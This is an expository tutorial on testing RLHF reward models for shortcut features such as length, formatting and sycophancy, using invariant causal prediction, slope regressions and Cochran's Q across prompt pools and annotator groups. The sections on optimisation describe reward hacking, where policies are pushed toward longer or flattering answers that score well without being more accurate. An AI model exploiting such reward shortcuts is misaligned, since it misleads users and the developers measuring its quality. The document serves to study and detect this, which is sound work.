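# Testing reward models for shortcuts by comparing prompt pools and annotator groups

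## Reward models, shortcuts and environments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. To build one, developers of language models have people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, then train the reward model until the preferred responses tend to get higher scores. They then use the scores to train a language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became best known through the release of ChatGPT, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

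People may prefer a response because its length makes it look thorough, because its bullet points are easy to scan, or because it agrees with them. A reward model trained on these preferences can learn to score length, formatting or flattery instead of the helpfulness or accuracy its developers wanted. One way to look for such shortcuts is to split the comparisons by prompt source or annotator group and check whether a property such as length affects preference equally in every subset.

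### From comparisons to scores

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) represents each record of preference data as a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label for which response the annotator preferred. Some projects collect finer judgements, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for each response, but according to Lambert, they usually reduce these to a chosen and a rejected response.

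To get a scorer, developers typically start from an existing language model and attach a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Fitting that number to the labels takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, the formula becomes

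P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, giving A 2.0 and B 1.2. The score margin, A's score minus B's, is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 69% of the time. The margin is also the log-odds of that choice, since ln(0.69/0.31) is about 0.8.

Training minimises −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if the annotator picked B, so a label that goes against the prediction moves the scores further. If many people judged this pair and three quarters chose A, the loss would be lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, where the model predicts a 75% chance that an annotator picks A. A well-fitted model therefore reproduces the odds of the annotators' choices, and the loss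 does not depend on their reasons for choosing.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores above leaves it at 69%, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the same holds for any shift that depends only on the prompt. So a score of 2.0 for an answer about eggs can't be compared with a 2.0 for an answer about tax law. The topic of a prompt also can't explain a preference by itself, because both responses share it. Topic can only affect a preference by changing how much some property of the responses counts. For example, readers might want brevity in a summary but care less about it in a story.

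### Features, slopes and shortcuts

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Answer A is ten words long: "About ten minutes, then put it straight into cold water." Answer B gives the same time in 110 words and five bullet points, with remarks on choosing a pan and the history of the egg timer. The two answers are equally correct.

A *feature* is any measurable property of a response, such as its length in words, its number of bullets or whether it answers the question. Style features are often easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. Correctness is harder to measure because a person or another model has to check it.

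The *slope* of a feature is how strongly a difference in that feature moves preference when the other measured features stay fixed. There are two slopes to keep apart. The human slope describes the annotators' log-odds of preferring a response, and the model slope describes the reward model's score margin. Here are some invented figures for the egg answers:

| Feature | B minus A | Human slope | Model slope |
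|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 words | 0.3 per 100 words | 0.5 per 100 words |
| Bullets | 5 | 0.08 per bullet | 0.1 per bullet |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The annotators' log-odds of preferring B are the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its human slope: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7, so about 67% of annotators pick B, the longer answer. The same sum with the model slopes gives a reward margin of 1.0, or a 73% probability of preferring B.

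The definition holds other measured features fixed because features often overlap. Long answers, for example, tend to have more bullets. If every extra 100 words came with five more bullets, an analyst who measured only length would report a human slope of 0.7 per 100 words instead of 0.3. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models that rely on several such style features at once, where the features correlate with one another and each carries some information about quality.

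The *intended value* is what the developers wanted the comparisons to capture, which for the egg question we can take to be accuracy. Annotators' actual choices differ from it, as the 67% shows. A *shortcut*, also called a spurious feature, is a feature that raises the score without tracking the intended value. Length and bullets are shortcuts here because together they produce the whole margin between two equally accurate answers. They would still be shortcuts if the reward model's slopes matched the human slopes exactly. The model would then have copied the annotators' habits, so agreement with held-out labels, the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, would not expose the problem.

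Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended value. Length is a difficult case because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, so researchers tend to define length bias with quality held constant. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines it as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard, under which length may affect a reward model's score in some cases but should not when correctness is the same.

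Length is the best-known possible shortcut, but there are others. One benchmark in the *BiasReducer* evaluation also has separate tests for authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Lambert defines sycophancy as agreeing too much with users' stated beliefs or flattering them, even when that means being less truthful. He considers verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and correct than sycophancy. That seems right, since a short script can count words and bullets but can't detect flattery.

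### How optimisation amplifies a shortcut

A mild bias in the labels can have a large effect once developers use the reward model's score to select responses or train models. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose sixteen drafts are equally accurate and differ only in length, from 50 to 400 words. By the human slope in the table, annotators comparing two drafts that differ by 100 words would choose the longer one about 57% of the time. The reward model picks the 400-word draft every time, because only length separates the scores.

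Reinforcement learning repeats that selection over many rounds. The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. If length raises the score, responses get longer with each round. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Lambert treats some restraint of this kind as a requirement, since the score is at best a proxy for what people want.

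Researchers call it *reward hacking* when optimising against an imperfect reward produces poor performance by the true standard. A reward model's errors can also affect more than one training run, because developers use the same reward models to filter data and to search automatically for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Fein and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models still have biases related to length and to the writing styles of particular language models, although several of the newer ones penalise long answers, whereas older ones favoured them.

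### Three factors behind every comparison

The shortcut must come from the preference data, which has three parts: the prompts people write, the responses language models produce, and how annotators label them. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, divides the data the same way, into instructions, response pairs and annotations, and criticises earlier work for treating a dataset as a single unit.

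Prompts, responses and labelling can each change how a feature relates to preference. For example, a list suits a request for a recipe but not a request for condolences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares a reward model's score to an Elo rating, which ranks chess players by their results against one another. An Elo rating depends on the field of opponents, so a reward model can come out differently when the same annotators compare a different mix of responses. Labelling covers the annotators, their instructions and their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a person's labels shift systematically with their state during annotation.

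An *environment* is a subset of the data that comes from one set of conditions. Two kinds matter here. A *prompt pool* is a set of prompts from one source, task or topic. An *annotator group* is a set of people, or of language models acting as judges, whose comparisons the analyst treats together. Moving from one environment to another can alter one of the three factors or all of them:

| Change of environment | Prompts | Responses | Labelling |
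|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt pool, same response models and annotators | Change | Change with the prompts | Same people and instructions |
| New dataset from another project | Change | Change | Usually changes |
| New annotator group, same response pairs | Same | Same | Changes |
| New annotator group, each person writing their own prompts | Change | Change | Changes |

Giving identical pairs to two groups of annotators is the cleanest of these comparisons. When annotators write their own prompts, the groups differ in much more than their preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more than lay users do. An analyst comparing experts with lay users in such data could not tell how much of a difference in slopes came from the annotators' preferences and how much from their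 prompts.

Swapping one public dataset for another has the same problem. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred response was the longer one in six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness:

| Dataset | Category | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 56% |
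| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 34% |

These shares are not adjusted for other differences between the two responses, so they are not slopes. One guess is that short refusals often win when the request is harmful. Still, the swing from 59% to 34% gives some reason to doubt that length has a constant effect on preference.

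Le and colleagues also tested how well a reward model trained on one dataset matches the labels in another. A model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels matched 79% of held-out HelpSteer3 labels but only 61% of Anthropic Helpful labels. A model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful matched 73% of Anthropic Helpful labels. Both datasets are about helpfulness, but they differ in prompts, in the sources and styles of the responses, and in labelling policy. Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

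Some experiments come closer to varying one factor at a time. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. This changed the responses as well as the prompts, as a new prompt pool always does, because a summary of a news article is a different sort of text from a summary of a Reddit post. A separate experiment in the paper kept an existing set of prompts and the existing labelling protocol, with GPT-4 as the judge, and used new models to write the responses.

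### The idea of the test

An invariance test estimates the slope of each chosen feature in every environment and checks whether that slope differs between environments by more than chance would produce. If a feature's slope changes with the prompt pool or the annotator group, at least part of its effect comes from conditions specific to an environment, so the feature is a candidate shortcut.

The test needs the features and a numerical score for each response, and any kind of system can produce the score. It works for a Bradley-Terry reward model, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, or a general-purpose language model that a developer has asked to grade answers from 1 to 10 (known as LLM-as-a-judge). If the judge only picks A or B, there is no margin to analyse, but the analyst can treat its verdicts as labels and the judge as another annotator group. Lambert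 reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which includes an instruction to ignore the length of the responses. The analyst can check directly whether a given judge follows this instruction by measuring its slope for length.

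## What invariance across environments shows, and about what

The reasoning behind an invariance test comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations. If annotators pick answers for being correct, they should do so on both history and arithmetic questions. If they only seem to prefer long answers because correct answers are often long, that apparent preference should weaken or reverse where correct answers are short.

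### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. It needs a target, a list of features that might cause the target, and data from at least two environments. For preference data, the target is the annotator's choice and the features are differences between the two responses. The procedure has three steps:

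1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of the target given those features is the same in every environment, and discard the set if it isn't.
3. Report the features that appear in every surviving set.

One of the paper's examples has a yes-or-no target, as preference data does. Peters and colleagues asked what causes American pupils to complete a bachelor's degree, using records of 4,739 pupils. They made two environments by separating pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college from those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two attributes had effects clearly different from zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

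To state the guarantee, write S* for the true set of direct causes, Ŝ for the reported set, and α for the highest acceptable probability that a test discards a set that really is invariant. Then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

S* is itself invariant, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever the test keeps S*, the features common to all the kept sets must lie inside it. The number of sets tested doesn't matter, because the kept sets can all share a false cause only if the test rejects S*.

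The guarantee only protects against including false causes in Ŝ, which may still leave out real causes and is often empty. With a single environment, Ŝ is always empty in principle, because there is nothing to compare and so the empty set passes the invariance test. Adding environments may enlarge, but never shrink, the set of causes that the procedure could find with unlimited data.

In simulations by Peters and colleagues, the procedure reported a false cause in at most about 5% of runs, as intended, while the error rates of other methods reached 40% and higher. They also applied it to yeast genes, where it identified eight pairs in which one gene seemed to affect the other. Experiments that deleted the supposed cause confirmed six of the eight, whereas random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

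### A small case with correctness and length

Suppose two language models, P and Q, answer questions from a history pool and an arithmetic pool. In every pair one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and one is longer than the other. Annotators care only about correctness, and they pick the correct answer 80% of the time in both pools. P has the correct answer in 70% of the history pairs and 40% of the arithmetic pairs. Whichever model wrote it, the correct answer is the longer one in 90% of the history pairs but only 40% of the arithmetic pairs. With two features there are four sets to test:

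| Features in the set | Share to compare | History | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P's answer wins | 62% | 44% | Discard |
| Length | P's answer wins when it is longer | 77% | 38% | Discard |
| Correctness | P's answer wins when it is correct | 80% | 80% | Keep |
| Correctness and length | P's answer wins when it is correct, at either length | 80% | 80% | Keep |

Correctness is the only feature in both surviving sets, so the procedure reports it as a cause. The procedure excludes length, although length predicts choices well within the history pool, where P's answer wins 77% of the time when it is longer and 32% when it is shorter. In the arithmetic pool, the shares are 38% and 50%. The slope for length alone is therefore positive in the history pool and negative in the arithmetic pool, but it is zero in both once correctness is held fixed.

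Applying the procedure literally to paired comparisons requires a meaningful order within each pair, such as by which model wrote the response. The table records whether P's answer wins. If the analyst instead shuffles each pair and records whether "answer A" wins, the share is 50% in every pool, whatever annotators care about. The empty set then survives, and the procedure identifies nothing. Comparing slopes avoids the problem because swapping the two responses reverses both the feature difference and the choice.

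### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that annotators follow the same rule in every environment. More exactly, there must be a set of features S* for which

choice = g(features in S*, noise),

where the function g and the distribution of the noise never change, and the noise is independent of the features in S*. The environments may alter the features in any way at all. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of the target meet this condition if each environment arises from changes to variables other than the target. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed. In the small case, moving from history to arithmetic changed both how often P was right and how length went with correctness, and the procedure still worked.

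An environment that acts directly on the choice breaks the assumption, as new instructions telling annotators to prefer short answers would. Splitting the data by something that happens after the choice, such as whether a second annotator agreed, can also break it. The split in the degree example is safer because pupils lived near or far from a college before they did or didn't get a degree. A prompt's source also comes before anyone labels the responses.

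Annotators also react to unmeasured features, such as tone. According to Peters and colleagues, an unmeasured cause does no harm if it has the same distribution in every environment and is unrelated to the measured causes. That seems unlikely for text, since tone often correlates with length and both vary with the prompt. If the assumption fails, there may be no surviving set. If some sets do survive, then with enough data the reported features still affect the target at least indirectly, as long as no effects cancel out exactly.

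The environments also have to differ in the right way. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues trained a classifier of toxic internet comments by invariant risk minimisation, a method that favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. They built two training environments in which comments about a demographic group were toxic unusually often, more so in one than in the other. The classifier relied less on mentions of the group than an ordinary one did, but it seems to have relied on comment length instead. When they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which carries information about length, accuracy was 80% on the training environments and 62% on a new one. When they used the average, which removes that information, accuracy fell to 50% on both, no better than chance.

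The way these environments were constructed did not vary the relation between length and toxicity, so length looked invariant. Adragna and colleagues say that length is clearly not a cause of toxicity. That is surely true of toxicity itself, but the classifier learned from people's toxicity labels, which a comment's length might well influence.

### Causing the choice, causing the score and belonging to the intended value

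Researchers often run together three claims about a feature: that it causes annotators' choices, that it causes the reward model's score, and that it belongs to the intended value. Different combinations are possible, even for a question as simple as how long to boil an egg:

| Feature | Causes choices | Causes the score | Belongs to the intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct time, when annotators check it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
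| Length, when annotators like long answers and the model has learned this | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length, when annotators ignore it but long answers in the training data were usually correct | No | Yes | No |
| Correct time, when annotators can't tell whether it is correct | No | No | Yes |

Invariant causal prediction, applied to human labels, addresses only the first of these columns. A version of the small case in which annotators do like long answers shows the limit. They pick the correct answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, in both pools. Correctness alone no longer gives an invariant prediction, because the correct answer wins 88% of the history pairs and 78% of the arithmetic pairs. The only set that gives an invariant prediction contains both correctness and length, so the procedure reports both as causes of the choice.

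That result is correct, but length is still a shortcut if the developers wanted accuracy. Adding more prompt pools or annotators wouldn't change this, because the procedure finds what influenced the annotators and doesn't test whether it should have.

Some papers settle that question by assumption. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the properties of a response that are needed to predict the reward from those that don't influence the "true reward". It gives length as an example of the second kind, so a good reward model would be insensitive to it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder that interferes with learning true human preferences, but accepts that annotators tend to favour longer text. If they do, length is part of what they prefer, and calling it a bias requires a view about what they should have preferred.

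This view is often sensible, but the developers have to supply it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch et al., 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

A feature can also affect the reward model's score without affecting any of the annotators' choices. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that do almost perfectly on held-out comparisons by relying on nuisance variables that are correlated with the real causes. Reinforcement learning then shifts behaviour to situations where that correlation no longer holds, and the resulting behaviour scores poorly on the true reward.

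Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a related effect. They took responses that already had ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated labels from a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on datasets that differed only in how strongly the two ratings were correlated:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in test | Accuracy, negative correlation in test |
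|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test accuracy in the middle column hardly changes, so a developer who checked only that would miss most of the damage. Both ratings caused the labels here, so the models presumably weighted them wrongly instead of relying on a pure shortcut. In UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the responses, the actual correlation between the two ratings is 0.63.

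The claims also need different evidence. A developer can test whether length causes the score by changing the length of a response and running the reward model again. Testing whether length causes annotators' choices requires data from people, and either an experiment or the assumptions above. To test the claim about the intended value, the developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the same annotators, such as an answer key.

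### Invariance to an edit

Rerunning the reward model on an edited response tests a different kind of invariance. Veitch and colleagues call a scorer *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else, never changes the output. Let X(z) be the response as it would read if the feature had the value z. A scorer f is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

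A reward model with this property for length would give the ten-word answer about eggs the same score as a padded version with the same content.

Counterfactual invariance concerns how a scorer rates individual responses, whereas invariance across environments concerns a statistical relation in several datasets, and neither implies the other. If a reward model's score rises by 0.5 for every extra 100 words in every prompt pool, its slope for length is invariant across environments, but padding an answer still raises the score. Length is then a *constant shortcut*, one whose slope is the same in every environment compared, and an invariance test can't detect it.

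The mismatch can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a reward model scores only correctness. In the small case, correct answers are mostly long in the history pool and mostly short in the arithmetic pool. An analyst who measured length but not correctness would see the model's slope for length change sign between the pools, and might report a length shortcut that doesn't exist.

It is hard to change only the length of a response, because extra words usually add content. Researchers can also look for signs of counterfactual invariance in unedited data. The signs to look for depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues illustrate this with product reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the votes. With star ratings, the label causes the text, because the reviewer already has an opinion of the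 product and writes the review to express it.

Suppose that camera reviews run long and that cameras get high star ratings. A scorer that predicts star ratings from a review's content, ignoring length, will still give longer reviews higher scores on average, because enthusiastic content and length both go with high ratings. Among reviews with the same star rating, the correlation between score and length should disappear. So the sign that a scorer ignores length is that its scores are independent of length *given the label*.

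If the scorer predicts helpful votes, its scores should be independent of length across all the reviews, provided that the type of product doesn't also affect the content and nobody selected the reviews by their votes. Holding the votes fixed would create a correlation between scores and length. A long review may have received some of its votes because camera shoppers vote generously, so a short review with the same number of votes probably had better content. A developer who trained the scorer to show the star-rating pattern here would penalise a scorer that wasn't using length as a shortcut.

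Preference comparisons resemble helpful votes, because annotators read the responses before choosing. That suggests testing whether the score margin is uncorrelated with the difference in length. But this reasoning holds only if length and the content that matters have no common source. A stronger language model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate, and even an ideal reward model would then tend to score the longer answer higher. If a developer instead asks a language model to write one good answer and one bad answer and labels them accordingly, the label comes before the text, as with star ratings.

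Finding the right pattern doesn't prove counterfactual invariance either, because Veitch and colleagues show only that the pattern is necessary. A reward model could give long answers +1 and short answers −1 on half of all prompts, and do the reverse on the other half. Long and short answers would then have the same distribution of scores, even though switching any answer between long and short would change its score by two points.

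### New prompts and new annotators

Prompt pools fit the theory behind invariant causal prediction better than annotator groups do. If the same annotators follow the same instructions, a new set of prompts changes the responses, but the annotators can still judge them by the same rule.

Prompt pools sometimes differ in their labelling objective as well as their prompts. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, for example, the helpful pairs have labels for helpfulness and the harmless pairs have labels for harmlessness, so an analyst comparing slopes between the two would be changing the prompts and the labelling rule together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version in which each pair also has a synthetic label for the other objective. They told their reward models which objective applied, but when each objective appeared only with its own kind of prompt in training, accuracy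 on the swapped combinations was just below 55%. Accuracy improved as they mixed more swapped combinations into the training data.

A slope can also change between pools when the rule hasn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level depends on the task. Say the best summary is 50 words long and the best story is 400. Going from 100 to 200 words then makes a summary worse and a story better, so the slope for length is negative in a pool of summaries and positive in a pool of stories. Annotators who judge length by what the task needs follow one sensible rule in both. An analyst who measured distance from the ideal length, instead of length itself, could find an invariant relation. So a changing slope makes a feature only a candidate shortcut.

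Changing the annotators is a change of environment that directly affects the choice. Suppose a second group judges the same pairs as the first and also cares only about correctness, but picks the correct answer 65% of the time instead of 80%. Correctness causes the choice in both groups, but no set of features gives the same prediction for both, because their choice probabilities differ even when every feature is the same. With enough data, the procedure rejects every set and reports no causes.

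Peters and colleagues regard this as a fairly harmless failure, since an empty report contains no false causes. But the report will be empty only if there is enough data to reject the wrong sets. With small groups, a set containing a feature that merely correlates with the real cause might pass the test by chance while the set of real causes is rejected. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because its proof relies on the real causes being invariant.

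Peters and colleagues suggest a way to keep the guarantee when only a few groups are unusual. The analyst decides in advance how many environments may break the rule, and keeps a set of features if it is invariant across the rest. With ten annotator groups, the analyst might allow any two to have labelled by a different rule, and so keep a set of features that is invariant across at least eight. This won't help if every group has its own standards.

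When two annotator groups judge the same pairs, a difference in their human slopes beyond chance shows that they disagree about something, but not which group is closer to the intended value. If medical experts give more weight to detail than lay users do, the experts may be recognising accuracy that the lay users miss. The groups may not even disagree about the measured feature. If both ignore length but experts like technical terms, and long answers contain more of these terms, the groups will still have different slopes for length when nobody has counted the terms.

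Agreement between groups is just as ambiguous, since the two groups may both prefer long answers. When both groups label the same pairs, the reward model's scores and slopes are the same for each group unless the model takes the annotator's identity as an input, so they add nothing to the comparison.

Where people would otherwise write their own prompts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses to annotators at random, which makes the pairs comparable but preserves any real differences in taste. The analyst can then run the invariance test across prompt pools separately within each annotator group, so that at least the annotators stay the same when the prompts change. This requires enough comparisons from each group in every pool.

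## Running the test, step by step

Invariant causal prediction searches every set of features, and with twenty features there are about a million sets. A simpler procedure puts all the measured features into one regression, fits it separately in each environment, and compares the slopes. This procedure needs a table with one row per comparison, listing the environment, the annotator's choice, the reward model's two scores, and the features of both responses.

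### Choosing and measuring features

The features should include both suspected shortcuts, such as length, and qualities the developers wanted, such as correctness. Leaving out correctness would distort the slope for length, as with the history and arithmetic pools.

Counting is the easiest way to measure a feature. A script can count words or list items, or check whether a response is longer than 300 words. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches text data for shortcuts automatically. In RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, most of the features it found were length thresholds, list-item counts and counts of formatting markers. In the instruction-following part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidates was statistically significant. That could mean that surface features don't matter there, or that the program can't express the ones that do.

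A language model can label features that a script can't count, such as politeness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used Claude 2 to suggest possible features and merged those with similar meanings, which left 24. A language model then judged which of the two responses had each feature in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Such labels need checking. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied what people prefer in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. They measured whether repeated runs of a labelling model agreed. They also mixed in questions with known answers, such as how many question marks a sentence contains, and rescored any batch in which the model got these wrong.

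A *sparse autoencoder* can find features that nobody thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turned each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained the autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words after seeing five pairs in which it was strong. Another model labelled 300 other pairs using only the description, and they kept the feature only if these labels correlated with its actual values. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, so they left out questions with objectively correct answers. An analyst who wants to include such questions has to measure correctness separately.

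To judge whether a feature list is long enough, Spangher and colleagues generated features in rounds and used the share of new ones in the last round to estimate how many were still missing. If 5 of the last 100 proposals are new, the next proposal has roughly a 5% chance of being new. The estimate covers only features that the same search could find.

Some features will overlap, which is acceptable as long as they aren't duplicates. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* assumes that length and hedging may be correlated but aren't the same measurement. When two features nearly always occur together, the data can't show which one matters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* warns that some of its individual effects may be unreliable for this reason, although most of the correlations between its estimated effects were below 0.3.

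The analyst must also decide which features count as shortcuts, preferably before seeing any slopes. Spangher and colleagues used one statistical check for features that carry information from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. They used another for features that matter only through their correlation with something else, as when first-person language is common in a popular genre. They also had a language model judge whether each feature was a valuable quality, so even their procedure doesn't identify shortcuts by statistics alone.

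### Estimating the human slopes

For each pair, the analyst subtracts the features of response B from those of response A. If A has 110 words and B has 10, the length difference is 100. The analyst then fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the differences into a probability:

P(annotator picks A) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ).

Here d₁ to dₖ are the feature differences and β₁ to βₖ are the human slopes. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the score.

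The order of the responses can spoil the comparison between environments. Many preference datasets list the chosen response first, so a regression with an intercept could fit the data perfectly by always predicting "first". Movva and colleagues swap the two responses at random to avoid this.

Length also needs to be in the same units in every pool. Suppose annotators have a length slope of 0.3 per 100 words in two pools, but the standard deviation of the length differences is 100 words in one pool and 200 in the other. If the analyst standardises length within each pool, the slopes become 0.3 and 0.6, and length appears to affect the annotators' preferences twice as much in the second pool. Using a single standard deviation, calculated over all the pools, prevents this.

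The way a feature is measured can have a similar effect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper, used the logarithm of the ratio between two summaries' lengths, so going from 50 to 100 words counts the same as going from 200 to 400. If annotators respond to ratios, a slope per 100 words will be steeper in a pool of short answers than in a pool of long ones, even if annotators follow the same rule in both. The test is therefore worth running with both measures of length.

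Each slope also needs a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Regression software provides one, or the analyst can use the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses the bootstrap for the preferences of model judges, restandardising length and refitting the regression for each resample. If each annotator made many comparisons, the analyst should resample whole annotators, because one person's choices are not independent of one another. The analyst should likewise resample whole prompts if each appears in many comparisons.

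### Estimating the model slopes

A reward model returns a number instead of a choice, so an ordinary linear regression gives its slopes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features. Two were *target* features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were *spoiler* features, which the developers did not set out to reward.

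Their regression was

score = prompt constant + sum of (slope × feature) + error.

Each prompt has its own constant, which absorbs anything that raises or lowers both responses' scores equally. With two responses per prompt, this gives the same slopes as regressing the score margin on the feature differences. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the other features explained more than 80% of its variation, and they corrected for testing many features at once.

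They compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus the Anthropic data. The slope for harmlessness rose from −0.85 without the Anthropic data to 2.09 with it, so the second model scored a harmless response about two points above a harmful one with the same other features. The slope for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still a sizeable reward for a spoiler.

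These slopes depend on which features the regression holds fixed. The spoilers it holds fixed include sexually explicit content and breaches of privacy, which are common reasons to call a response harmful, so the figure of 2.09 describes only the harm that remains when those features are equal.

The labels are another weak point. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses on the target features in 73% of the pairs, so the slopes for helpfulness and harmlessness come from only the other 27%. Revel and colleagues also found that labels could change with the language model that produced them, and they warn that using one model's labels to evaluate another can be circular. After training on the Anthropic data, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In the pairs that both reward models got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward models,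 and it agreed with the human annotators in only 34%. The annotators may have been careless on those pairs, or the two kinds of model may make the same mistake.

As a check, Revel and colleagues had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in sentiment were the only statistically significant predictor of new errors. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds of an error rose by 13%.

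Revel and colleagues estimated one slope per feature for the whole dataset, whereas an invariance test needs one for each environment.

### Testing whether the slopes are equal

Here is a constructed example. An analyst has three prompt pools (advice, coding and trivia) and estimates two human slopes in each. The units are standard deviations, and every slope has a standard error of 0.1:

| Feature | Advice | Coding | Trivia | Mean | Q | p |
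|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.467 | 32.7 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Formatting | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The column headed Q is Cochran's Q, a standard statistic for checking whether several estimates agree. To calculate it, take each slope's distance from the mean, divide by the standard error, square the result and add up:

Q = Σ (slope − mean)² / SE².

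If the standard errors differ, the mean gives more weight to the more precise slopes. For length, Q is 18.8 + 0.4 + 13.4 = 32.7 (the terms shown are rounded). If the true slopes are equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of environments minus one, so two here. Q would then exceed 5.99 about 5% of the time and reach 32.7 or more about 8 times in 100 million.

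So annotators don't give length the same weight in all three pools, which makes length a candidate shortcut. The formatting slopes differ by less than chance would usually produce, but formatting could still be a shortcut with the same weight in every pool.

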